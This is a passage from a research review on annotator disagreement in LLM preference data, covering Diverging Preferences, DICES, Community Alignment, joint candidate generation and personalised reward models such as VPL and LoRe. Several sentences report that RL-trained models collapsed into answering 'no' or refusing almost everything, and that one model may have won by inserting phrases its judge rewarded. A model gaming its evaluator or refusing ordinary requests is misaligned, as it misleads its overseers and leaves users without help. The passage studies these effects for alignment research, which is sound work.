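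Looking only at the 100 relevant pairs would help, but length can distort the result there too. If the religious reply is usually the longer one, a model that only counts words will appear to have learned the majority's religious preference. A fair test must include pairs that differ in viewpoint but not in length, with accuracy on them reported separately, alongside the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response.

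## What annotators disagree about when several judge the same pair

Some annotators prefer shorter responses even where longer ones usually win. It is easiest to see what divides annotators when several of them judge the same pair. *Diverging Preferences*, the most detailed study of this kind, released and analysed the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

Diverging pairs, where annotators chose different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference, made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, in line with the low kappas for both datasets. MultiPref annotators stated whether their preference was slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, a one-point difference between scores counted as slight and anything larger as significant.

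Strong opposition was less common, with annotators significantly preferring opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. HelpSteer2 has a smaller share of diverging pairs but a larger share of strongly opposed ones, perhaps because HelpSteer2's two-point gap between scores is a milder judgment than calling one response significantly better.

### Ten causes of disagreement

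To find out why preferences diverged, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list in the same way.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail or explanation to give | 38% | 44% |
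| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | Which of several valid readings to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | Whether there was a mistake, or how much it mattered | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing was better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal against refusal | How to decline a request | 20% | 0% |
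| Safety | Whether a request was harmful | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model could do the task | 4% | 4% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes.

None of the ten categories is political, moral or religious opinion, though refusals come closest. One MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response rejected the idea and the other offered some methods, so annotators may well have disagreed about the ethics of hitting animals. Another user asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and said that Latinos are not privileged. Annotators who disagreed over that pair may have held different views about ethnicity, or only about how bluntly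 a chatbot should correct someone.

The samples are small. If the percentages come from 50 pairs per dataset, the 38% for verbosity has a margin of error of about 13 points. A cause that never appeared among 100 pairs could still account for up to 3% of diverging pairs, or about 120 pairs in MultiPref. The coders agreed only moderately on the exact set of causes for each pair (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). They inferred those causes from the responses, without asking the annotators.

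### Reward models on diverging pairs

The researchers then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels favoured one response as firmly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. It gave its favoured response an average 78.6% chance of winning on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, and 79.8% on diverging pairs. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average was about 66%.

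The result for HelpSteer2 is less stark. A model trained to predict average scores put the two responses 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 0.86 on ties, so the gap for diverging pairs was about halfway between the other two.

Majority labels hide disagreement between annotators, but training a reward model on every annotator's label did not make strongly diverging pairs easier to detect. The detection method looked for pairs whose two responses received similar rewards. On MultiPref, its AUROC was 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels, both slightly worse than guessing (0.5). One possible reason is that people tend to hold strong opposing preferences when two responses are very different, and a reward model may score such responses far apart.

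The proposed repair replaces each response's single reward with a normal distribution, which has a mean μ and a variance σ². The difference between two rewards then also follows a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim N\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar responses similarly. During training, it rises with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference within 0.5 of zero corresponds to a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 to a slight preference, and anything larger to a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances so that the predicted share of each answer matches the share of annotators who gave it.

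Suppose two responses have the same mean. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If it is 2, only 20% will call it a tie, and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. A single-number reward would be equal for the two responses in both cases.

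With this change, AUROC on MultiPref rose from 0.458 to 0.615, and the model predicted individual choices just as accurately as before. On HelpSteer2, the best detector, which predicted how annotators' scores would spread over the five-point scale, raised AUROC from 0.482 to 0.648, but its accuracy on choices fell from 68.3% to 65.9%. Both original AUROCs were below the chance level of 0.5, so the improvement over guessing is smaller than these gains, at 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.15 on HelpSteer2.

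A developer can tell from a large variance that people disagree about a response, but not what they disagree about or who is on which side. A long-winded reply and a partisan one could have the same variance.

The researchers suggest removing diverging pairs from training or handling them separately, and removing divisive prompts from benchmarks in which a language model acts as judge. Such a judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, about as often as in pairs on which annotators agreed (73%). In WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, the researchers examined the 50 prompts that their model ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always favoured compliance. Removing these prompts would be fairer to models that refuse or ask for clarification, but applying the same filter to training data would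 also delete evidence of what a minority wants.

### Lists, paragraphs and individual annotators

Annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 unsurprisingly disagreed mostly about style and interpretation, because nobody designed the responses to differ in values. Community Alignment is a better test because its responses do differ in some values, but format still divided people most. When Movva and colleagues fitted annotator-specific slopes, the slopes for paragraphs against lists had by far the widest spread. The feature with the next widest spread was also about format, namely whether a request for a draft gets finished prose or an outline.

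Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second statistical method and on separate halves of the annotator pool. The spreads were strongly correlated across these analyses, so which features divide people does not depend on a few annotators.

They also tested whether a person's taste in format carries over from one conversation to another. They fitted a common model to the less active half of the annotators. For each of the others, they used between 1 and 16 conversations to adjust the model's weight on paragraphs versus lists, then predicted that person's remaining choices. With 16 conversations, AUC rose by 1.1%. The gain is small, but random slips would not produce it, because a slip in one conversation does not help predict choices in another. At least some of the disagreement about format therefore reflects consistent differences in taste.

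Movva and colleagues ran this test on format partly because tailoring format to the user is less risky than tailoring political content. They did not run it on features related to values. The smaller spreads for those features do not prove that annotators share values, because each slope is an average over many prompts. Someone who wants a religious reply when grieving and a practical one when planning a trip could have a slope near zero on spirituality. Movva and colleagues did find that some preferences varied with annotators' country, gender or politics.

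### Carelessness or real difference

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements reflect individual preference rather than annotator error. Xu and colleagues, who argue that datasets should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, cite the study as evidence that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of cases. The study's taxonomy does not support that figure, because its "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, such as a false statement about an algorithm, that some annotators missed or thought unimportant. It has no category for annotators who misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher can find a plausible reason for a disagreement even when an annotator's mistake caused it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that separating error from legitimate variation is still difficult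 in practice.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for caution. Its 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF in two ways. In one task, they scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, at a different time and in a different order, they chose between the two responses or declared no preference. Each pair had two annotators, who judged it in both tasks.

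When choosing directly, two different people gave the same answer 59% of the time. The preference implied by one person's scores matched their own direct choice only 60% of the time. The gap is wider after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.50 for the same person and 0.40 for different people. Even so, much of what looks like a difference between people also appears within one person when the task changes. Outright reversals, where a person's scores favoured one option and their direct choice the other, made up only 12% of cases. In the other mismatches, the person had no preference in one of the tasks.

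Few pairs divided people in both tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured the overlap between the most disputed items in each task at 0.25, where 1 would mean the items were the same. They conclude that disagreement depends more on task design than on the pair. That conclusion may be too strong, because the two tasks measure disagreement differently. Two annotators can differ by three points on how good a response is and still agree that it is better than the alternative.

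Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that disagreement can come from several valid ways of looking at a question. For example, Malaysia's year of independence could be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three judges marked each of the three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. On 79% of prompts, a majority of the judges accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most of them found acceptable.

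The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more responses with majority support is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. Their written reasons are more convincing. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted a pragmatic reply, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it was balanced and offered realistic options.

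Annotators who would be happy with either response still have to pick one in a forced choice, so some apparent disagreement may come from people with only mild preferences. The definition of a diverging pair reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it requires only one annotator to have a strong preference.

Chua and colleagues wanted one response to agree with the prompt's position, one to disagree and one to take a balanced view. On sensitive prompts, however, the models sometimes gave similarly cautious answers, so participants saw less disagreement between responses than planned.

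### Differences between groups

Careless clicks should not depend on a person's politics or gender, so consistent differences between groups are evidence that some disagreement is real. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. About three people rated each reply on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Ratings of emotional awareness were about 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than among white participants. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories and probably describe odds rather than points on the rating scale.

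Members of the same group still disagreed a great deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Someone's group alone is therefore a poor predictor of their ratings, and a separate model for each group would miss much of the variation.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement before training. Keeping every rating reduced the trained models' toxicity by 53% more than using majority votes. They take this as a sign that dissent contains useful information about safety. But averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, even though an average doesn't show who dissented either. So the benefit may come from recording how toxic people found a reply, rather than from preserving minority views.

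Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built the DICES dataset to study opinions about safety (*DICES Dataset*, 2023), and few datasets have as many judgments per item. In one part, 123 Americans judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. About 22% of the conversations concerned race and 14% politics. The researchers removed 19 raters (15%) for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, so carelessness is a significant concern. But with 104 raters left, a handful of careless ones could not turn broad agreement into an even split.

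On 30% of the conversations, the crowd's majority saw no safety problem where an expert did, while the reverse happened on 4%. Agreement within ethnic groups also varied, with Latino raters agreeing most with one another by one measure and white raters by two others. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences of belief from the effects of errors and badly designed questions.

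Ali and colleagues and the DICES team could find differences over gender, race and politics because they showed people material on those subjects. HelpSteer2's sample contained no disagreements about safety or how to refuse, hence its zeros in the table of causes, although both were common in MultiPref. This is probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which often lead to refusals, and not because HelpSteer2's annotators all agreed about safety. Having several people judge the same pair can show that they differ, and a large enough group can show how many are on each side, but only for the responses they are shown.

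## A survey of 15,000 people and an experiment on generating the choices

Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people to choose among responses written to differ in viewpoint. They also tested whether models can learn these preferences from candidate responses generated in the usual way. They used what they found to build Community Alignment.

### Responses written to differ in values

The survey uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values, which favour reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and are associated with low trust and tolerance, to self-expression values,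 which include environmental protection, gender equality and a say in political decisions. People's answers about the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable help place them on these dimensions.

Zhang and colleagues began with a pilot study of about 200 people in each of five countries, who evaluated prepared responses and wrote some of their own. The pilot also covered gender roles and individualism versus collectivism, but the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions divided people most, so 70% of the prompts in the main survey tested one of those two.

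The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It matched each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the United States. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" and "Help me talk to my mom". For each prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote a default response and several others meant to reflect different values. The researchers picked three of the others, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced response. Participants then chose their favourite from these three and the default.

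A traditional or survival-oriented choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expressive one 1. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of these scores, excluding prompts where they chose the default response. In all five countries, people's positions were spread widely around a balanced centre, with a substantial number in every quadrant.

Some of that spread is probably due to chance. Americans chose the default response 61% of the time, and only about 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. A typical American therefore made only five or six non-default choices on those prompts, or about three per dimension. If someone picked at random among the three remaining responses, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the averages of many such people would also spread widely around a balanced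 centre.

They would also look much the same in every country, as the survey's participants did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the participants looked similar because everyday prompts do not bring out the national differences that questions about God and abortion do. Both explanations could be partly right. The survey shows that each kind of response appealed to many people, but not how much of the variation in their choices reflects lasting differences between people.

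### Why so many people chose the default

Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. They may have favored it partly because the responses written to express a value were often less helpful.

When the user asked how to change a flat tyre, the default response described the steps. The survival-oriented response promised a step-by-step guide without providing one, and the self-expressive response suggested treating the job as a meditative process. When the user asked for keyboard shortcuts, the default response listed six, the survival-oriented response listed three, and the self-expressive response listed none and asked about the user's workflow. The traditional response to a question about the origin of mitochondria credited a "divine hand". A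 devout participant might well reject that answer and still want a religious reply when grieving.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have considered more than the intended values. They also point out that participants were judging responses to someone else's prompts, and might apply other criteria when the prompts were their own.

### Twenty-one models in one quadrant

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 20 responses per prompt from each model. A judge built on GPT-4o compared each response with the balanced one from the survey. When answering in English, nearly all the models fell in the quadrant that combines secular-rational and self-expression values.

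This quadrant matches 41% of people's scores. To get this figure, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model received on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. By a rough calculation that assumes those lowest scores were 0.5, about 40% of people would meet this condition even if everyone picked three responses at random on each dimension. The 41% is therefore weak evidence about how many users the models serve badly.

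The calculation also leaves out the default response, which usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive and which people in three countries chose most of the time. When Zhang and colleagues included it, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, closer to the models. But many people in every country stayed on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension remained balanced.

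The evidence that the models resemble one another does not depend on any of this. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four responses drawn independently from one model contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word, did not reliably raise these figures; a model can vary its wording and still give the same secular advice.

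Language made more difference. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way as those in English, though less strongly, while in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. When asked in English to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity, but when asked in Hindi it put more weight on free access and saving time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generating responses in one language and translating them into another could add variety, but they did not test this. The models they surveyed date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

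### Generating the candidates together

Suppose 1,000 users write "I'm struggling with a loss", and each candidate reply has a 4% chance of offering religious comfort. With four independent candidates per request, annotators would see a religious option for about 150 requests. Taking each candidate from a different model hardly helps if every model offers religious comfort about as rarely. Zhang and colleagues observe that the models can offer religious comfort but seldom do so by default.

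Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which generates the candidates together so that each makes similar ones less likely. They give one model a single instruction: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The instruction doesn't name any values, but because the model writes all four responses in sequence, the second can differ from the first. If the first reply to the grieving user says that healing takes time, the next is more likely to suggest something else, such as the support of the user's faith.

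With this instruction, average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values. At 60% coverage, annotators would see a religious reply for about 600 of the 1,000 requests.

Negative correlation can't explain all of that increase in the example. If religious replies still made up 4% of candidates, coverage could not exceed 16%, even if no set contained two of them. The instruction must also make religious replies more common overall. A developer could do that by requesting a religious reply and a secular one separately, but would first have to know which viewpoints to request. Asking for "diverse values" avoids that requirement but gives the developer less control over which viewpoints appear.

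Generating replies together works better with some models than with others. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's independent replies began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it generated four together, one suggested talking through the unfinished task, another proposed five minutes of work, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. Qwen 2.5 produced much less variety, and all four of its jointly generated replies simply agreed to chat.

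### Training on three versions of PRISM

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better coverage improves learning. They paired PRISM's opening prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, with three sets of candidate responses. Llama 3.3 70B produced two of the sets, one by sampling candidates independently and the other by generating them together. The third set was PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, an older group than the 21 in the survey.

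This experiment used a GPT-4o judge instead of human participants. The judge chose the candidate that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values, and settled ties at random. The researchers repeated this for both ends of each of the two dimensions.

They then tried four ways of adapting a model to the judge's choices:

- Prompt steering put ten prompts and their chosen responses in the model's instructions.
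- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the chosen responses.
- DPO, applied after supervised fine-tuning, trained it to favour the chosen response over each of the three rejected ones.
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning also applied after supervised fine-tuning, had the model write new responses and rewarded those that the judge preferred to a candidate from the dataset.

Finally, the same judge compared the adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training had no measurable effect on the target value. The table gives the range of win rates across the three methods that retrain the model and two sizes of Llama.

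| Target value | One model, independent candidates | 21 models, independent candidates | One model, candidates generated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

Having one model generate the candidates together worked better than sampling them independently from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues summarise the change as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%, which is fair for three of the four values. Gains were smaller for secular-rational values, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way.

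But the claim that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from independent candidates is too strong. Models trained towards survival values on PRISM's original responses won 60–65% of comparisons, with standard errors of about one percentage point. They had learned something, though much less than models trained on jointly generated candidates.

Prompt steering was the least reliable method. With jointly generated candidates, it reached 77–86% for self-expression but only 43–53% for survival values. Ten examples may be too few to show what the chosen responses have in common, especially when the shared feature is a concern for security and the prompts cover many subjects.

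### One judge for labelling and evaluation

The judge agreed with the researchers' labels on 86% of 120 test pairs for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. The same judge labels the training data and evaluates the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is not circular because the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, whatever they are. If a model can learn them from jointly generated candidates but not from independent ones, the difference must come from how the candidates were generated.

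That reply supports the comparison between datasets, since the same judge evaluated all three. It gives less support to the size of the win rates, because a model can win by learning anything the judge associates with the target value. One model steered towards secular-rational values was asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food. It opened with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and twice called itself a critical thinker. The judge may have rewarded these phrases as well as the argument. The judge also assessed only the target value, so a model could win with a less helpful answer.

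When the target of reinforcement learning was traditional or survival values, models trained on independent candidates tended to collapse into refusals, and some trained on PRISM's original responses answered "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the penalty for drifting from the starting model separately for each run. They often set it higher for independent candidates, and a higher penalty would by itself keep win rates closer to 50%.

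However, joint generation still had an advantage when the penalties were equal. With traditional values as the target, the smaller Llama model won 51% of comparisons after training on Llama's independent candidates and 83% after training on jointly generated ones. The gap was similar with DPO, which used the same penalty for nearly all runs.

The judge's labels were also unusually easy to learn from. It applied one value to thousands of prompts, whereas a typical PRISM participant made few comparisons and cared about many other things. If training on independent candidates accomplishes little even with labels like these, it is unlikely to do better with one person's choices. The same differences make the success of joint generation harder to extend to real people.

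Zhang and colleagues also consider their positive result weaker than their negative one. They use two broad dimensions because a preference dataset should at least let a model learn preferences this basic, so a failure on them is serious. They concede that success on them doesn't show that joint generation would help with other values. As evidence that it might, they point to example sets that contain values outside the two dimensions, and they expect the best test to come from research that uses Community Alignment.

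### How Community Alignment was made

For the new dataset, Zhang and colleagues recruited a separate group of 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, through a data-labelling company rather than YouGov. The annotators worked in two waves, in the spring and autumn of 2025, and earned between $28 and $90 an hour. They made 233,319 comparisons, each a choice among four responses. Of these comparisons, 66% were in languages other than English. The median annotator contributed 67 comparisons from 26 conversations.

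Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the candidates. At the start of a conversation, annotators saw three responses generated together and one default response. At each later turn, all four responses were generated together. The model was now instructed to leave out openings such as "From Y perspective", because annotators could easily have recognised the intended value from them without reading the answer.

The researchers told annotators to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. Annotators also explained their choice for 44% of comparisons. To check attention, the researchers included tasks in which only one response was relevant, for example a school science essay alongside a cruise booking, a recipe and a joke. They removed more than 350 people who failed several quality checks.

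The researchers asked annotators to write some of the prompts themselves, about something important to them, such as religion, family or politics. The rest came from a prepared list of 1,146 English prompts and their translations, so that many people could judge the same responses. The researchers used a model to write this list and told it to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. They also asked it to make some requests more specific, for instance by turning a request for help with a company culture statement into one about a luxury hair salon chain. Strong differences in viewpoint are therefore unlikely on most of the prompts that many annotators share.

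The annotators are more diverse than those behind older datasets, but they are not representative of their countries' populations. All of them had to know some English because the task instructions were in it. Among those in the United States, 33% placed themselves on the political left and 17% on the right, and 42% had at least some graduate education. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education as they had intended.

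### Sustainability where nobody asked for it

A model that has to express diverse values in its responses to a request about a hair salon may mention values that have little to do with the request. Movva and colleagues found a clear example in Community Alignment, where one response emphasized sustainability and eco-friendly options more than the other in 13% of pairs. That emphasis lowered the response's win rate by 34 percentage points at equal length.

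Movva and colleagues think hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to be the main cause of this, because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In the examples they read, sustainability appeared to be irrelevant to what the user had asked. A developer who sorted choices by the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions could nevertheless take these choices as a preference for survival values, because environmental protection is one of the self-expression values.

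The annotators' politics are only indirect evidence, since centrists and people on the left can also dislike unsolicited environmental advice. But the examples fit the survey, where people often preferred the plain default to a response that worked a value into an ordinary request. In both cases, the response that expresses a value more strongly may also be less useful, and a single choice cannot show whether the value or the usefulness mattered.

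This weakens the case for the instruction more than the case for joint generation. A developer could ask for responses that differ in values but answer the question equally well, and drop sets in which some candidates are off topic. It would also help to analyse prompts where the value is relevant. For example, PRISM includes a request for help with a sustainable small garden. Someone who rejects a reply about sustainability in that conversation is more likely to be expressing a view about sustainability.

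### Evidence from other datasets and later research

*Value Drifts* (2025) provides independent support for the negative result. It examined how models' stances change during training and found that preference optimisation on standard datasets hardly altered the values they had acquired from supervised fine-tuning. This was probably because the preferred and rejected responses in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback differed little in stance. Most pairs differed mainly in verbosity, tone or writing style.

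A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), raises doubts about how much disagreement joint generation produces in Community Alignment. It measured how far responses agree with users' claims. In 67.8% of 9,432 English comparisons, the chosen and rejected responses agreed with the user equally. The chosen response agreed more in 16.5% and less in 15.7%, so annotators showed almost no tendency to reward agreement.

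That symmetry is good news for developers who worry about training models to flatter users. It also means that in about two-thirds of comparisons, the responses agreed equally with the user's claim, so annotators could not show whether they preferred more or less agreement. Such responses can still appeal to different values, so this does not contradict the coverage figures. But anyone who wants to learn which users prefer to hear objections would have to rely on the remaining third.

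### Other ways to vary the candidates

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build alignment data, describes three alternatives to simply asking a model for diverse values. Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several plausible responses and the likelihood of each. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on a range of valid outputs. DivPO changes how responses are selected, keeping those that are both good and rare.

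Verbalized Sampling, the more elaborate prompt, may add little to a plain request to generate all the answers together. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it performed about as well as the plain request, and sometimes worse. When GPT-4o gave 20 answers to each of a set of simple questions, coverage was 67% with the plain request and 62% with Verbalized Sampling. With a different prompt wording, Verbalized Sampling did better than the plain request on a small Llama model, so the ranking isn't settled. These experiments counted distinct answers rather than viewpoints.

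Developers can also change the model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a chat model's layers to their state before chat training, which makes a wider range of answers likely. Combining this with Verbalized Sampling gave the most diverse answers to open-ended questions in all three model families tested, and a high share of them were correct. This could help when a prompt alone fails to produce a rare reply, though a wider range of correct answers does not guarantee a wider range of values.

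Another option is to take candidates from people. *CommunityBench* (2026) uses Reddit comments and selects contrasting ones with a rule called maximal marginal relevance. If x is the request and S the set of comments already selected, the usual form of the rule adds the comment c with the highest value of

$$\lambda \, \text{sim}(c, x) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{s \in S} \text{sim}(c, s)$$

Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The left term rewards relevance to the request, and the right penalises resemblance to a comment already in the set. *CommunityBench* also mixes comments of different popularity and emotional tone, and rejects any pair with a similarity of 0.8 or more.

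This selection is also negatively correlated, but it includes a relevance check that "diverse values" lacks, which might have excluded unsolicited advice about sustainability. However, embedding similarity is a poor measure of viewpoint, so the selection might discard a religious condolence because it resembles a secular one.

*PLURAL* (2026) starts from people's values instead of a model's responses. It uses a language model to turn a person's answers to an international values survey into a realistic question, an answer the person would probably prefer, and one they would probably reject. Every pair is therefore meant to contain a contrast in values. But the person never sees either answer, so the preference is a model's guess. Zhang and colleagues' survey gives a reason to doubt such guesses, because dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not separate them when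 people chose between chatbot responses to everyday requests.

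## Tests of reward models that learn individual preferences

A personalised reward model must infer what a person wants from a few of their choices. In the earlier population, where 70% of people favour a religious reply and 30% a secular one, a newcomer has a 30% chance of belonging to the minority. If the newcomer picks a secular reply over a religious one, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 76%, and a second such choice raises it to 96%. If the newcomer instead chooses only between two secular replies, the chance stays at 30%.

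### A hidden vector or a shared basis

Poddar and colleagues automate this kind of inference in Variational Preference Learning (VPL). They assume that a hidden vector z, a short list of numbers, captures whatever makes one person's preferences differ from another's. A neural network called the encoder reads several pairs that a person has judged and returns a probability distribution over z. The reward model takes z as an additional input. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

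$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\big[\log \Pr(y \mid x, A, B, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here C is the set of pairs the person has judged, q is the encoder's distribution, and p is a fixed distribution, the same for everybody. The left term is higher when z helps predict the person's choices. The right term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as q moves away from p. A person's past choices therefore influence z only if the improvement in the predictions outweighs the penalty.

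If they don't, the encoder may return nearly the same distribution for everyone, and the reward model then ignores z. Researchers call this posterior collapse. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) observed it when they applied VPL to longer and more complex simulated control tasks. They also point out that VPL needs a fixed number of judged pairs from each new person.

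Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapt a technique from recommender systems. They assume that everyone's reward is a weighted average of a few basis functions R₁ to R_B, which the whole population shares:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{B} w_{u,j}\, R_j(x, y), \qquad w_{u,j} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{u,j} = 1$$

Two basis functions are enough for the example population. Both reward detail, but one adds two points for a religious viewpoint and the other subtracts two. Majority members put all their weight on the first, minority members put all theirs on the second, and someone indifferent to religion would put half on each. LoRe learns the basis functions and the weights together from many people's choices. For a new person, it keeps the basis functions fixed and estimates only the weights, which should take far fewer choices than learning a whole reward model.

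### Planted users

Poddar and colleagues found few public datasets in which annotators had different aims, so they created simulated users with known preferences. In their Pets dataset, two users rank four kinds of animal, agreeing on the best and the worst but not on the order of the middle two. An ordinary reward model predicted 95% of choices correctly, because the users agree on five of the six pairings. On the pairing they disagree about, it was 63% accurate, while the researchers' own method, VPL, was 100% accurate.

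A harder test used UltraFeedback's ratings of separate qualities to simulate two users, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest one. The researchers removed pairs on which the users agreed. If both users judge every remaining pair, a shared reward model cannot do better than 50%, since any prediction is right for one user and wrong for the other. With models built on GPT-2, the ordinary model was 49.8% accurate and VPL was 74.7% accurate. With the larger Llama 2 7B, the figures were 47% and 76%.

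This shows that VPL can separate two types of user, but the filter made the task much easier than it would be with real annotators. The two users disagreed on every pair given to the encoder, so a single answer was in principle enough to identify the user. With four users, each preferring a different quality, some pairs did not distinguish every user from the others, and VPL's accuracy was only 61%, compared with 53% for the ordinary model.

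Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, simulate larger and more varied populations. They collected answers to 10,402 prompts from eight strong chat models and had ten published reward models score every answer. Each simulated user's score for an answer is a randomly weighted average of the ten models' scores. They wanted all the answers to be of high quality because, they write, responses in typical RLHF datasets differ obviously in helpfulness or length.

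The simulated users do disagree, since a majority of them preferred the same answer on only about half of the prompts. When the researchers instead prompted one reward model to judge as different kinds of people would, a majority preferred the same answer on close to 90% of the prompts. Prompting one model to play different people therefore seems to produce much less disagreement than combining different reward models.

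It is less clear what the PersonalLLM users disagree about. Zollo and colleagues hoped the answers would differ in political viewpoint and culture, but the features they tested to explain the users' choices were formality, educational value, emotion, length, formatting and the like. They also put survey questions to the simulated users, whose responses resembled the spread of American opinion more closely than those of the language models in an earlier study. That is some evidence that the reward models favor different opinions, but not that the eight chat models' answers express different opinions. Reward models are usually trained on many people's pooled choices, so a PersonalLLM user is a mixture of compromises between people's preferences rather than a model of one person's. Zollo and colleagues offer the users as a testbed for developing methods and do not claim that they are realistic.

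On this testbed, LoRe predicted 94% of choices when each user closely resembled one of the ten reward models, compared with 86% for both an ordinary reward model and VPL. But Zollo and colleagues build their users with the same formula that LoRe assumes, a weighted average of a few shared functions. The result therefore shows that LoRe can recover such weights where they exist, but not whether people's preferences have this structure.

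### Eight methods compared

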